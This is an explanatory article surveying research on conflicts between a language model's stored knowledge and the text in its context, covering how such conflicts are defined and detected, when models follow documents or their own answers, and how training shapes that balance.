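# Detecting conflicts between what a language model knows and what its context says

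## What is a conflict between a model's knowledge and its context?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It can answer a factual question from its weights or from its context. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well, and they store many facts as a result. The context is the text that the user or the surrounding software supplies for that question. Often the two sources agree, or only one of them contains an answer. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports an answer incompatible with the one the model gives from its weights.

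Suppose a model consistently answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. Someone then pastes in a travel article with the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and asks again. The model might still answer Canberra, switch to Sydney, or give one answer and mention the discrepancy. The conflict exists as soon as the article is in the context, whichever response the model gives.

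Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights, also called parameters, alone. Saying that a model "knows" something is shorthand for this, and doesn't imply that the model understands it or that it is true. The context is all the text the model receives during use. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists instructions, retrieved documents and the results of software tools as sources of context, which also includes earlier turns of a conversation. Researchers measure parametric knowledge by asking the model a question without supporting documents, and call the result the closed-book answer.

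Much of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search component fetches documents for a question and places them in the context before the model answers. RAG supplies facts that are missing or outdated in the model's weights. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes conflicts as unavoidable in such systems because RAG does not change the weights.

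### How a model turns text into an answer

The program works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a model assigns a probability to a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

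Given the text "The capital of Australia is", the model computes each vocabulary token's probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, which experimenters prefer because it removes chance from the choice. When the travel article comes before the question, the same computation gives different probabilities because they now depend on the article too.

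The model processes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each token enters as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. Attention heads and feed-forward blocks make these additions. An attention head computes weights over the current and earlier positions in the text, gathers information from them in proportion to those weights, and adds it to the current position. Within the network, a word in the travel article can affect the position where the answer appears only through attention heads. A feed-forward block works on each position separately, and researchers have likened it to a memory in which learned patterns respond to the incoming vector and add the content associated with them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a normalising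 function turns the scores into probabilities.

Context and parametric knowledge do not divide cleanly between attention heads and feed-forward blocks. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites earlier work that found that some attention heads specialise in context and others in memory.

### Testing for a conflict

*That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict in a way that can be tested experimentally. The model's response to a question without any context is its closed-book answer. A context conflicts with that answer when, given the question, the context's claim and the answer cannot both be true. The experimenter then gives the model the context and the question together and sorts the response by whether it matches the closed-book answer, the context, or neither. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the response matches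 the context. For each of two tests, one on world capitals and one on Olympic winners, Bae and colleagues drew 30 items and generated 29 conflicting contexts per item, which gave 870 responses to sort.

This procedure does not check whether an answer is true, and Bae and colleagues state that neither label implies a correct response. If a model wrongly answered "Sydney" on its own, it would be in conflict with an article giving Canberra by the same test. A conflict is a relation between one text and one model, so an article that contradicts one model may agree with another. Xu and colleagues therefore consider it crucial to select questions for each model that fit what that model knows.

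The simplest version of the test needs very little text. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, first alone and then after one assertive sentence giving a different answer. The weak point of this design is the closed-book answer, the one given without context, because a single reply may be a guess that would change if the question were reworded. Sun and colleagues counted a belief as the model's own only if the model gave the same answer under every phrasing they tried, with greedy decoding, and also rejected the alternatives. Simple yes-or-no checks would not have been enough, because models tend to agree with whatever the questioner asserts. They treat the beliefs that passed as a conservative lower bound.

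Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, instead kept a question only if each of their five models answered it correctly at least 80% of the time. Of the 150 questions they sampled, 86 passed both this filter and an earlier check for suitability. Filters like this make it more certain that each conflict is real, but they also remove facts that a model only half knows, which presumably come up often in ordinary use.

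Answers can differ without being incompatible. A document that places Australia's seat of government in the Australian Capital Territory differs from "Canberra" in wording and level of detail, but the two do not conflict. Cattan and colleagues wrote instructions in 2025 for classifying disagreements among search results, reprinted in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026). They count differences of detail as no conflict, and they put complementary answers, where an underspecified question has several correct replies, in a separate category. A detector that only compared strings would flag both as conflicts.

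### Disagreement among documents and within the weights

Xu and colleagues call the Canberra case a context-memory conflict and distinguish it from two other kinds. In an inter-context conflict, pieces of the context contradict each other, as when one retrieved article gives Sydney and another gives Canberra. This can happen even if the weights hold no answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, study only this kind and divide it into six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights are inconsistent, typically because the training data contained contradictory statements, and the model gives different answers to different phrasings of one question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*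 (2026) gauges this with semantic entropy, a measure of how much the meaning of a model's answers varies.

In practice, the three kinds overlap. Liu and Roth (2025), in *Conflicts in Texts*, cite a finding that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google return conflicting evidence. If two articles give incompatible answers, a model with its own answer must disagree with at least one of them, so a conflict between documents also creates a context-memory conflict. When the weights are inconsistent, the model has no settled closed-book answer for the context to contradict. Context-memory conflict is the most studied of the three, and the term "knowledge conflict" usually refers to it.

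### Objective and effective conflict

The input can also contradict the model's knowledge without affecting the answer. Suppose the travel article mentions the capital only in passing, and the user asks when the Sydney Opera House opened. The article still contradicts the model's knowledge of the capital, but the answer need not depend on which city is the capital.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, whose study of probes that run during generation introduced the terms, call the contradiction between the input and the model's knowledge an objective conflict. It depends only on the input and the weights. An effective conflict is that contradiction becoming active in the model's processing: at a given step, the model relies on facts that cannot both be true. The relation between the two runs in one direction only, which they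 express as an inequality:

P(effective conflict at step t | objective conflict in the input) < 1

Objective and effective conflicts also require different evidence. An objective conflict is established by comparing the document with the model's closed-book answer, without considering the model's run on the document. An effective conflict can appear only in that run, and it is harder to label because a person or another model has to judge at which steps the incompatible facts influenced the model. A detector that flags nothing on the Opera House question has missed an objective conflict, but it may be right that no effective conflict occurred.

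### Who is right

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) score each source 1 if its answer matches the real-world answer and 0 if it doesn't. If the question has a single correct answer, two incompatible answers cannot both score 1, so either only the first source is right, only the second is right, or neither is.

| Case | Context | Closed-book answer | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
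| Document right, model wrong | "Matt Garman is the chief executive of Amazon Web Services" | Andy Jassy | The post changed hands and the weights hold the earlier name |
| Model right, document wrong | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | Canberra | The document contains an error, a joke or a planted falsehood |
| Neither right | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | Melbourne | A false document meets a gap in the model's knowledge |

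The Amazon example comes from Liu and Roth; Garman took over in June 2024. It illustrates one of the two main causes of conflict that Xu and colleagues identify, which is that a model's weights become outdated. In such cases, researchers treat the up-to-date context as correct. The other cause is misinformation in the context, which they treat as wrong. Pham Van and Tran give the example of a search engine that advised users in May 2024 to put glue in pizza sauce, an answer that was faithful to its source, a joke in a forum thread.

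Both causes are common enough to matter. In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about a thousand questions from four standard collections, with ten passages per question retrieved through Google Search. The model's knowledge and the retrieved text conflicted in 19.2% of cases. In those conflicts, the model was right 47.4% of the time and the retrieved text 52.6%. These shares add up to 100%, so the count doesn't allow for cases in which both were wrong, and the model is now old. Still, on these figures, always believing the retrieved text in a conflict would give the right answer only slightly more often than choosing between the two at random.

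Could the conflict itself indicate who is right? Pham Van and Tran answer with Bayes' rule. Among conflicts, let ρ_c be the share in which the context is right and ρ_m the share in which the model is right, and let E be any evidence the system has. Then:

log [P(context right | E) / P(model right | E)] = log (ρ_c / ρ_m) + log [P(E | context right) / P(E | model right)]

The first term on the right is a base rate, which depends on where the system gets its documents. Only the second term can distinguish one conflict from another, and it is zero for any signal that is equally likely whichever source is right. One such signal is a measure of how far apart the two answers are. Suppose one model has learned Canberra and its context gives Sydney, while another has learned Sydney and its context gives Canberra. The distance is the same in both cases, but the model is right in one and the context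 is right in the other. With the shares from Wang and colleagues, the odds therefore stay at 52.6 to 47.4 however strong such a signal is. A signal that also reflected how firmly the model held its answer might help identify the correct source, but only measurement can show whether it does.

Users do not always want the answer that is true of the world, either. If a user asks which city the article gives as the capital, the model should answer Sydney. Sun and colleagues point out that some tasks require the context, some require parametric knowledge and some require both, so the same response to the same conflict can be a success or a failure depending on the task.

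### Three detection tasks

A detector of knowledge conflicts might answer any of three questions, and each needs its own labels.

- Does a conflict exist? The examples are prompts whose context contradicts the closed-book answer and prompts whose context agrees with it.
- Which source will the model follow? Every example contains a conflict, and the label records whether the response matched the context or the closed-book answer.
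- Which source is right? The label has to come from outside both.

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) studied two separate questions: whether a conflict exists, and which source the model uses when one does. For the first question, they gave a model questions with either supporting or contradicting evidence and trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart. For the second, they used only the contradicting evidence and split the cases by the answer the model gave.

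Their classifiers were probes, which researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states. A probe is small, and in its common linear form it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and converts the result to a probability. The model's own weights stay fixed during this training. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that this does not show the model uses it.

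A model's visible behaviour can also show that noticing a conflict is separate from choosing a source. In multiple-choice tests where every prompt contained a conflict, Luo and colleagues found that only about a third of responses flagged it. The more common failure was "silent adoption", in which the model followed the false document without mentioning the contradiction. In "flagged adoption", the model pointed out the contradiction but still gave the document's answer.

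Whether a conflict exists is also easy to confuse with which side is correct, because a dataset can contain only one kind of conflict. Luo and colleagues kept only questions the models answered correctly and paired them with false documents, so in every conflict in their data the model is right and the document is wrong. On such data, a detector that only detects disagreement would look like a perfect detector of falsehood, but it would flag the true document in the Amazon example.

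Reports on detectors often use two measures of performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It summarises how well the detector ranks cases but doesn't set a threshold for raising an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm at a chosen threshold. For example, five false alarms in a hundred harmless prompts is a rate of 5%.

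A detection score is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a positive case, and titles and abstracts can mislead on this. Bae and colleagues report detecting knowledge conflicts with up to 80.65% accuracy. They got this figure from the best layers of their largest model, using a probe trained on factual questions and tested on programming tasks. The probe's labels recorded whether each response drew on the model's weights or on the conflicting context. The figure therefore measures how well the probe predicts which source the model follows, not how well it would separate conflicting prompts from harmless ones.

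## When does a model follow the context, and when its own knowledge?

The first experiments on this question seem to contradict each other. In 2021, question-answering models often kept an answer they had learned even when the passage gave a different one. Two years later, newer models accepted contradicting passages almost every time. Much of the difference came from how the researchers wrote the passages. Later experiments found that the outcome also depends on how well known the fact is, whether the model has already given its own answer, and what the user asks it to do.

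### Swapped names and fluent passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created conflicts by swapping names in existing passages. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan", then asked the model whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered Germany.

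Their main model was T5, an early language model from Google. They trained it further on Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, with one retrieved passage per question. They then kept only the questions that it answered correctly from the unaltered passage. For the altered passages, they recorded how often the model gave the original answer (p_o), the substitute (p_s) or something else, and calculated a memorization ratio:

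M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

This model rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%. The remaining answers matched neither. Longpre and colleagues examined 40 of these and found that the model had invented nearly half.

The ratio depended heavily on how familiar the answer was. It was 29.5% on questions the model had trained on, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that training, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. So when T5 answered from its own knowledge instead of the passage, it was mostly using what it had learned from question-answering training, not from its original training. The model was also more likely to ignore the passage when the swap was absurd. When a name replaced a number or a date, it kept a familiar original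 answer at least 83% of the time.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that passages made by swapping one name for another were too easy to reject. They took a sentence that described Washington D.C. as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument, and replaced the city with London. ChatGPT still gave Washington D.C. as the capital, perhaps because the country and the monument still fit that city.

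Xie and colleagues therefore built a second kind of passage for the same eight models. They recorded each model's closed-book answer, chose a different answer of the same type, and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One passage described a city called Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France, with a royal palace and the seat of government. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question on which a model changed its closed-book answer after reading its own argument for that answer. The models then chose among their own answer, the passage's answer and "uncertain".

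The models often kept their own answers when names were swapped, but mostly switched when given the written passages. When two written passages both contradicted the model, the memorization ratio ranged from 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, with GPT-4 at 8.9%. One small model kept its own answers more often, despite the fluent text, on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, where its ratio reached 44.9%.

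The same models read both kinds of passage, so the change can't come from newer models being more compliant. But the written passages were not only more fluent; they also contained more supporting detail, which matters by itself. When ChatGPT saw one passage for each side, it chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time. That share fell to 18.8% when Xie and colleagues cut the contradicting passage down to a bare answer.

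### The amount, wording and order of the evidence

Models can also keep their own answers when the text that contradicts them is coherent. In *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave six models short statements that contradicted their closed-book answers. On Natural Questions, GPT-4 kept its own answer almost half the time.

Li and colleagues explain this by how firmly a model holds its answer. They asked each question in seven paraphrased forms, grouped the answers that agreed, and calculated a memory strength:

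S = Σ (nᵢ / 7) × log(nᵢ / 7)

Here nᵢ is the number of answers in group i. Seven matching answers give 0, the maximum. One different answer lowers S to about −0.41. The strongest of the four question groups has a cut-off of −0.25, so it contains only questions on which all seven answers matched. Every model kept its own answer more often as S rose. Natural Questions covers better-known subjects than PopQA, which helps explain why GPT-4 kept its own answer here but followed the context in the experiments by Xie and colleagues.

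They also compared ways of strengthening the evidence. Several paraphrases of the same statement were more effective at changing models' answers than exact repetition or added detail. The paraphrases added no new information, so a model can change its answer merely because a claim appears in several forms.

A model is more likely to keep its own answer when some of the context supports it. Xie and colleagues measured a memorization ratio of 8.9% for GPT-4 when it was given two contradicting passages and no supporting ones. The ratio rose to 50.3% with one supporting passage and two contradicting ones, 65.4% with one of each, and 91.0% with two supporting passages and one contradicting one. Search results often disagree with each other, so this mixed setting may be closer to ordinary retrieval than a single false document is.

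The order of the passages strongly affected some of these models. Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, kept its own answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's rates were nearly the same, at 60.9% and 62.7%.

The way a user phrases a claim also affects whether a model accepts it. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on false alternatives to 3,462 facts, each worded in 19 ways. They counted a model as persuaded only if it both denied the true answer and affirmed the false one. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", appeals to authority and formal language persuaded models more than average. "My brother believes the capital of France is London", claims with "might be" and counterfactual sentences persuaded them less. It is sensible for a model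 to give less weight to the sentence about a brother's belief, since it doesn't assert that the belief is true, but the greater effect of formal language is harder to justify.

A model may also drop its own answer when the context doesn't contradict it. Xie and colleagues gave models a passage unrelated to the people or places in the question. Llama2-7B chose its own answer only 6.3% of the time and an answer drawn from the irrelevant passage 92.4% of the time. ChatGPT mostly chose "uncertain". A high context-following rate can therefore reflect a general tendency to answer from whatever text is present.

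### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that much of the disagreement in this literature comes from comparing experiments on three different situations. In the first, the model is given only a document that contradicts its knowledge. In the second, the model gives its own answer before it receives the document. In the third, the model is instructed which source to trust.

Jeripity Venkata put the same 450 PopQA questions to five models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, in 9,970 separate calls. The questions formed three equal groups by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article: 27 to 373 for obscure subjects, 379 to 2,864 for the middle group, and 2,893 to 492,490 for well-known ones. The one-sentence documents gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The instruction test used 100 of these questions.

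The context-following rates for the obscure and well-known groups were:

| Model | Document alone: obscure | Document alone: well known | After own answer: obscure | After own answer: well known | Told to use own knowledge: obscure | Told to use own knowledge: well known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
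| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 55.9% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 76.5% | 39.4% |

When given only a document, four of the five models followed it at least 94% of the time, even on well-known subjects. Llama followed it less often, partly because some of the random wrong answers in the documents were absurd. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of US senator Rand Paul.

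In the second situation, the software showed the model its own closed-book answer as an earlier turn and then introduced the document. Across all 450 questions, the context-following rate fell by about 14 percentage points for Claude and GPT-5.5, 12 for Llama, 2 for Gemini and 43 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's fall overstates how often it kept its first answer, because 25.5% of its replies matched neither that answer nor the document. Among replies that matched one of them, it still followed the document about 72% of the time.

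The effect of popularity also became clear in this situation. Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document about 24 points less often on well-known subjects than on obscure ones. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% for GPT-5.5 on well-known facts, but its results show that figure for obscure facts and 71.0% for well-known ones.) Jeripity Venkata modelled the relationship with a logistic regression for each model:

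log [P(follow) / (1 − P(follow))] = α + β × log(page views + 1)

The estimates of β ranged from −0.38 to −0.50. For Claude, β was −0.39, so ten times as many page views cut the odds of following the document by about 59%. Gemini's estimate was the least certain, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated replies matching neither source as a third outcome.

GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message stated the model's earlier answer, but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared in a real earlier turn. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the structure of the conversation. However, only the version with the real turn introduced the document with the words "New source disagrees". That warning may have caused part of the drop, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

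Instructions had the largest effect on most models. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed it in every reply that matched either the document or their own knowledge. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the document in 6.1% of such replies, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. Changing only the instruction therefore shifted the rate by 29 to 94 percentage points. Jeripity Venkata calls instructions the most powerful variable in the study, but an earlier answer reduced DeepSeek's reliance on the document more than the instruction did.

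Gemini hardly defended its earlier answers, yet it ignored the document when told to. That deference was therefore a default, and the knowledge needed to answer without the document was still available.

The study has a single author and uses one-sentence synthetic documents, mostly about films, books and other creative works. It never varies how fluent a document is, so its explanation of the split between Longpre and Xie rests on their experiments. The models' closed-book accuracy was only 39.6% to 62.0%, so many of the obscure questions tested how easily a model drops a poor guess. When a message reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it followed the document on 56.6% of the questions it had answered correctly and 83.0% of those it had got wrong.

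### What the task requires

Telling a model which source to trust is only the simplest way a task can favour one. To measure how much the task matters, Sun and colleagues held the knowledge fixed and varied the task. The models had to copy a sentence from a passage, answer only from the passage, answer only from their own knowledge, or report both views. In a fifth task, the models received two conflicting passages with no instruction about which to trust.

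Each passage either matched the model's answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. One question was how the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, had formed. If the model's answer was a boulder, a plausible contradiction would be the pull of Mars's gravity, and an absurd one would be an alien dance party.

Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge did little harm when the task was copying, and the most when the model had to ignore the passage and rely on its own knowledge. On that task, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage matched its knowledge, 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly, and 71.8% when the contradiction was absurd. When the task was to answer only from the passage, it also scored about 31 points lower with an absurd passage than with one that matched its knowledge.

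In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini obeyed both kinds of instruction far better than GPT-5.2, although Llama and DeepSeek often followed the document when told to use their own knowledge. The test materials probably explain part of the gap with GPT-5.2. Sun and colleagues drew their questions from datasets in which each question has two or more acceptable answers, so a plausible contradiction often had real support, and a model that adopted it wasn't necessarily accepting a falsehood. They also found that stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not the ordering of the three kinds of passage. Instructions can greatly change how much a model relies on each source, but the source it is told not to use can still affect its answers.

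Sun and colleagues found that whether models follow plausible text more than absurd text depends on the task. When models had to answer from the passage, plausible passages had no strong advantage. When models received one passage that agreed with their knowledge and another that contradicted it, all six scored higher if the contradiction was absurd, by 1.8 to 13.2 points. GPT-5.2 scored 6.9 points higher.

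That second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The score rewards a model for reporting both answers, so a higher score means that the model reported the disagreement more fully, not that it accepted the absurd passage. An absurd claim may be easier to identify as a separate view. On the own-knowledge task, where following the passage was an error, plausible text misled models more. Plausible passages seem more likely to replace the model's own answer, but models don't reliably report their contents more often.

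Repetition had a clearer effect. In the two-passage task, models that failed to report both answers sometimes gave only the contradicting one. These cases made up 23.1% of errors when the contradicting passage appeared once and 48.1% when Sun and colleagues repeated it. When they instead added an explanation for the contradiction, the share was almost unchanged, at 23.2%. Li and colleagues also found that restating a claim had more effect than elaborating on it.

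### Popular facts and changeable facts

Popularity is a proxy for how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. But a model may learn several versions of a fact that appears often, such as the name of a prime minister. Such facts might seem the easiest to update from a document, because the model has not learned a single answer.

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the reverse in *DYNAMICQA*. Context changed models' answers most easily on static facts. They sorted 5,689 questions into static facts, temporal facts (which change over time) and disputable facts (which depend on a point of view). They identified temporal facts by counting edits to the relevant entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Three models with about 7 billion parameters answered each question with and without a context. The context changed Llama-2's answer to match it in 78.4% of static cases and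 61.0% of temporal ones, and the gap was 17 to 19 percentage points for all three models.

They also measured how far a context moved the whole range of answers a model might give. They sampled ten answers with the context and ten without, and grouped each set by meaning. They then averaged the divergence between the groups' probability distributions:

CP = (1 / (R × U)) × Σᵣ Σᵤ KL(pᵣ, pᵤ)

R is the number of groups without the context, U is the number with it, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Among temporal facts, the score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and +0.10 with the subject's popularity. The correlation with popularity is weak and has the opposite sign from what one would expect if popular facts resisted change. In a regression that combined the predictors, both popularity and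 edits were associated with less persuasion, and edits had the larger effect. All the predictors together explained about 14% of the variation.

On this basis, a keynote paper from the same research group, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, still ranks changeability above popularity as a predictor of resistance. Jeripity Venkata tested the claim on the 450 PopQA questions and found that popularity predicted resistance, while edit counts added nothing (p = .893). Popularity and edit counts had almost no correlation with each other (−0.002).

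These results don't directly contradict each other. Who directed a film doesn't change, so edits to the film's entry are weak evidence of whether a model has learned competing answers. Jeripity Venkata also counted all edits to an entry, including those unrelated to the question.

A more serious challenge comes from a 2024 study of another dataset, MuLan, which reported that changeable facts are easier to override. *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* (Dey, Ounis and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both the DynamicQA and MuLan results, then applied each study's method to the other's data. MuLan's changeable facts were easier to override by either method. With MuLan's method, DynamicQA's temporal facts were harder to override for three of four models and no different for the fourth. The disagreement therefore comes much more from the choice of facts than from the choice of method.

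DynamicQA's labels may be unreliable. Of its 2,495 temporal facts, 1,369 have an edit count of just two, which may reflect a correction or a change of wording rather than a change in the fact. MuLan instead classifies facts by the type of relation, so it treats a head of government as changeable and a place of birth as fixed. The models tested on DynamicQA also had low closed-book accuracy, between 12% and 23% on static and temporal facts after Dey and colleagues fixed an error in the original scoring code. Many of the "persuaded" cases therefore involved a model that did not have the correct answer before it saw the context.

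MuLan is also limited because its prompts begin with "Imagine that", which encourages the model to accept the new fact. In the newer Gemma 3 family, changeable facts were easier to override only in the middle of three model sizes, and the other two showed almost no difference. Dey and colleagues conclude that it remains an open question whether context reliably resolves conflicts over changing facts.

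### How large each effect is

These effects come from different models and baselines, so their sizes are only roughly comparable. When models already follow a lone document at least 95% of the time, that rate can rise by at most 5 percentage points.

| Factor | Comparison | Size | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Only the document" against "your own knowledge" | Context-following 29 to 94 points lower (Jeripity Venkata) | Strong for the direction; the size depends on the model, the wording and the passage |
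| Support for the model's own answer in the context | One passage on each side against two contradicting passages | Memorization ratio 39 to 57 points higher on PopQA (Xie and colleagues) | Consistent across eight models, all of them old |
| An earlier answer by the model | After its own answer against a document alone | Context-following 2 to 43 points lower (Jeripity Venkata) | One study, in which the prompt wording also changed |
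| Popularity | Well-known against obscure subjects, after the model's own answer | Context-following 2 to 31 points lower (Jeripity Venkata) | Good, when the model's own answer is also in play |
| Changeability | Changing against fixed facts | 17 to 19 points harder to override in DynamicQA (Marjanović and colleagues); 12 to 30 points easier in MuLan (Dey and colleagues) | Disputed, including the direction |

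The way a passage is written belongs near the top of this list, because changing it moved the same eight models from often resisting the passage's claims to mostly accepting them. It is unclear which feature caused the change, since the fluent passages were also fuller and more detailed. There is better evidence about repetition. Two separate groups found that restating a claim sways models more than adding detail or explanation does.

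Several results suggest that models are more likely to keep their own answers on popular questions. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4 kept its own answer on about 80% of the most popular questions when it saw one passage supporting that answer and one contradicting it, and Li and colleagues' results on memory strength fit the same pattern. But popularity hardly mattered for current models other than Llama when they saw a single document on its own. In that setting, knowing a fact firmly does little to stop a model from following one confident sentence that contradicts it. Model size and training also affect all of these rates.

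## How do model size and training shift the balance?

Two finished models can differ in size, in the text they learned from and in later tuning, so comparing how often they follow the context does not show which of these matters. To find out, researchers have to change one and hold the others fixed. Models are usually pretrained to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, then instruction-tuned on examples of requests and good responses. Both stages, and the reinforcement learning that often follows, can change how often a model follows the context.

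### How pretraining text teaches a model to use both sources

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small, eight-layer model from scratch on invented biographies, so they controlled all of its training data. The biographies covered 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and field of study.

Every 100 training steps, the researchers ran three tests. In the recall test, they asked the model about people from the training text and gave it no context. In the reading test, they asked about people who never appeared in that text, and supplied a paragraph about each person along with paragraphs about two others. In the conflict test, they asked about people from the training text but supplied a paragraph with altered facts, and recorded whether the model gave the learned fact or the altered one.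 No test sentence was identical to a training sentence, so the model could not pass by completing a memorised sentence.

Kim and colleagues first varied how often each fact appeared in a training document. When each fact appeared only once per document, the model learned to recall facts but could not use the context at all. They then put two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in shuffled order. The model can predict a fact only from its weights the first time it appears in such a document, but can also copy it from the earlier paragraph the second time. This model learned to use the context before it learned to recall facts.

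When the context conflicted with the learned facts, however, the model consistently followed the context, even though it gave those facts an average probability of 0.998 when asked without context.

A small amount of error in the training text changed this. Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random values and left the later paragraphs correct, so a model that always copied would be wrong about 1% of the time. Early in training, the model still followed the context in conflicts, but as its recall became reliable, it shifted to its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues attribute the shift to accuracy, since copying makes the predictions worse once recall is right more often than copying.

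The shift made the model worse at reading answers from the context, even for people about whom it had learned nothing. By the end of training, it answered only 31.5% of the reading test, which covered such people, correctly. Its attention had moved from the relevant fact in the context to the person's name in the question, which is where recall starts.

So far, every person had appeared equally often. Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people rarely, and Kim and colleagues imitated this with a Zipf distribution, in which the probability of drawing the person at frequency rank r is:

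P(r) = (1 / r) / Σₖ (1 / k)

With 50,000 people, the most frequent 5% account for about 74% of all appearances and the least frequent 5% for less than 0.5%. The model could not learn the rare people well, so copying from the context remained useful throughout training. The reading test improved greatly:

| Share of facts altered in training | Reading test, all people equally frequent | Reading test, skewed frequencies |
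|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

These figures measure accuracy on unfamiliar people, not how often the model follows the context. In the conflict test, the model trained with skewed frequencies and 1% error learned to keep its own answers about the most frequent 5% of people. It followed the context for the least frequent 5%, even on some facts it could recall without context. When trained with skewed frequencies but no errors, the model rarely kept its own answer, however confident it was.

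This gives a possible origin for the popularity effect found in finished models, but the result was sensitive to the training data. The reading ability decayed when the distribution was flatter. Recall never developed when the distribution was much steeper, or when the training text covered 100,000 or 200,000 people instead of 50,000. The 1% figure therefore applies to this set-up and can't be assumed to hold for web text.

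To see whether real models develop in the same way, Kim and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. They asked about the capitals of real countries to test recall and the capitals of invented ones to test reading. Pythia-6.9B learned to use the context before it could recall capitals reliably. In conflicts, it first followed the context and later shifted towards its own knowledge. OLMo-7B, another open model, developed similarly. These results support their account, but they can't show whether repetition, errors or skewed frequencies produced the pattern, because web text contains all three.

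### Longer training windows

If a model learns to use context because earlier text helps it predict later text, more helpful earlier text might also reduce how much it needs to store. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tested this by varying the training window, the number of tokens a model can use at once during training. They pretrained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens.

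At all four model sizes, scores on multiple-choice questions without supporting documents rose until the window reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined. Removing the long-range context while keeping the sequences equally long eliminated both the rise and the decline. Both therefore seem to depend on the useful information in the window rather than the length of the sequences.

They also give a theoretical reason. Let I_k(ρ) be the smallest amount of information about a task that the weights must contain for a model with window k to keep its error at or below ρ. A longer window m includes everything in the shorter window k, and a model can ignore the extra text, so:

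I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ) for m > k

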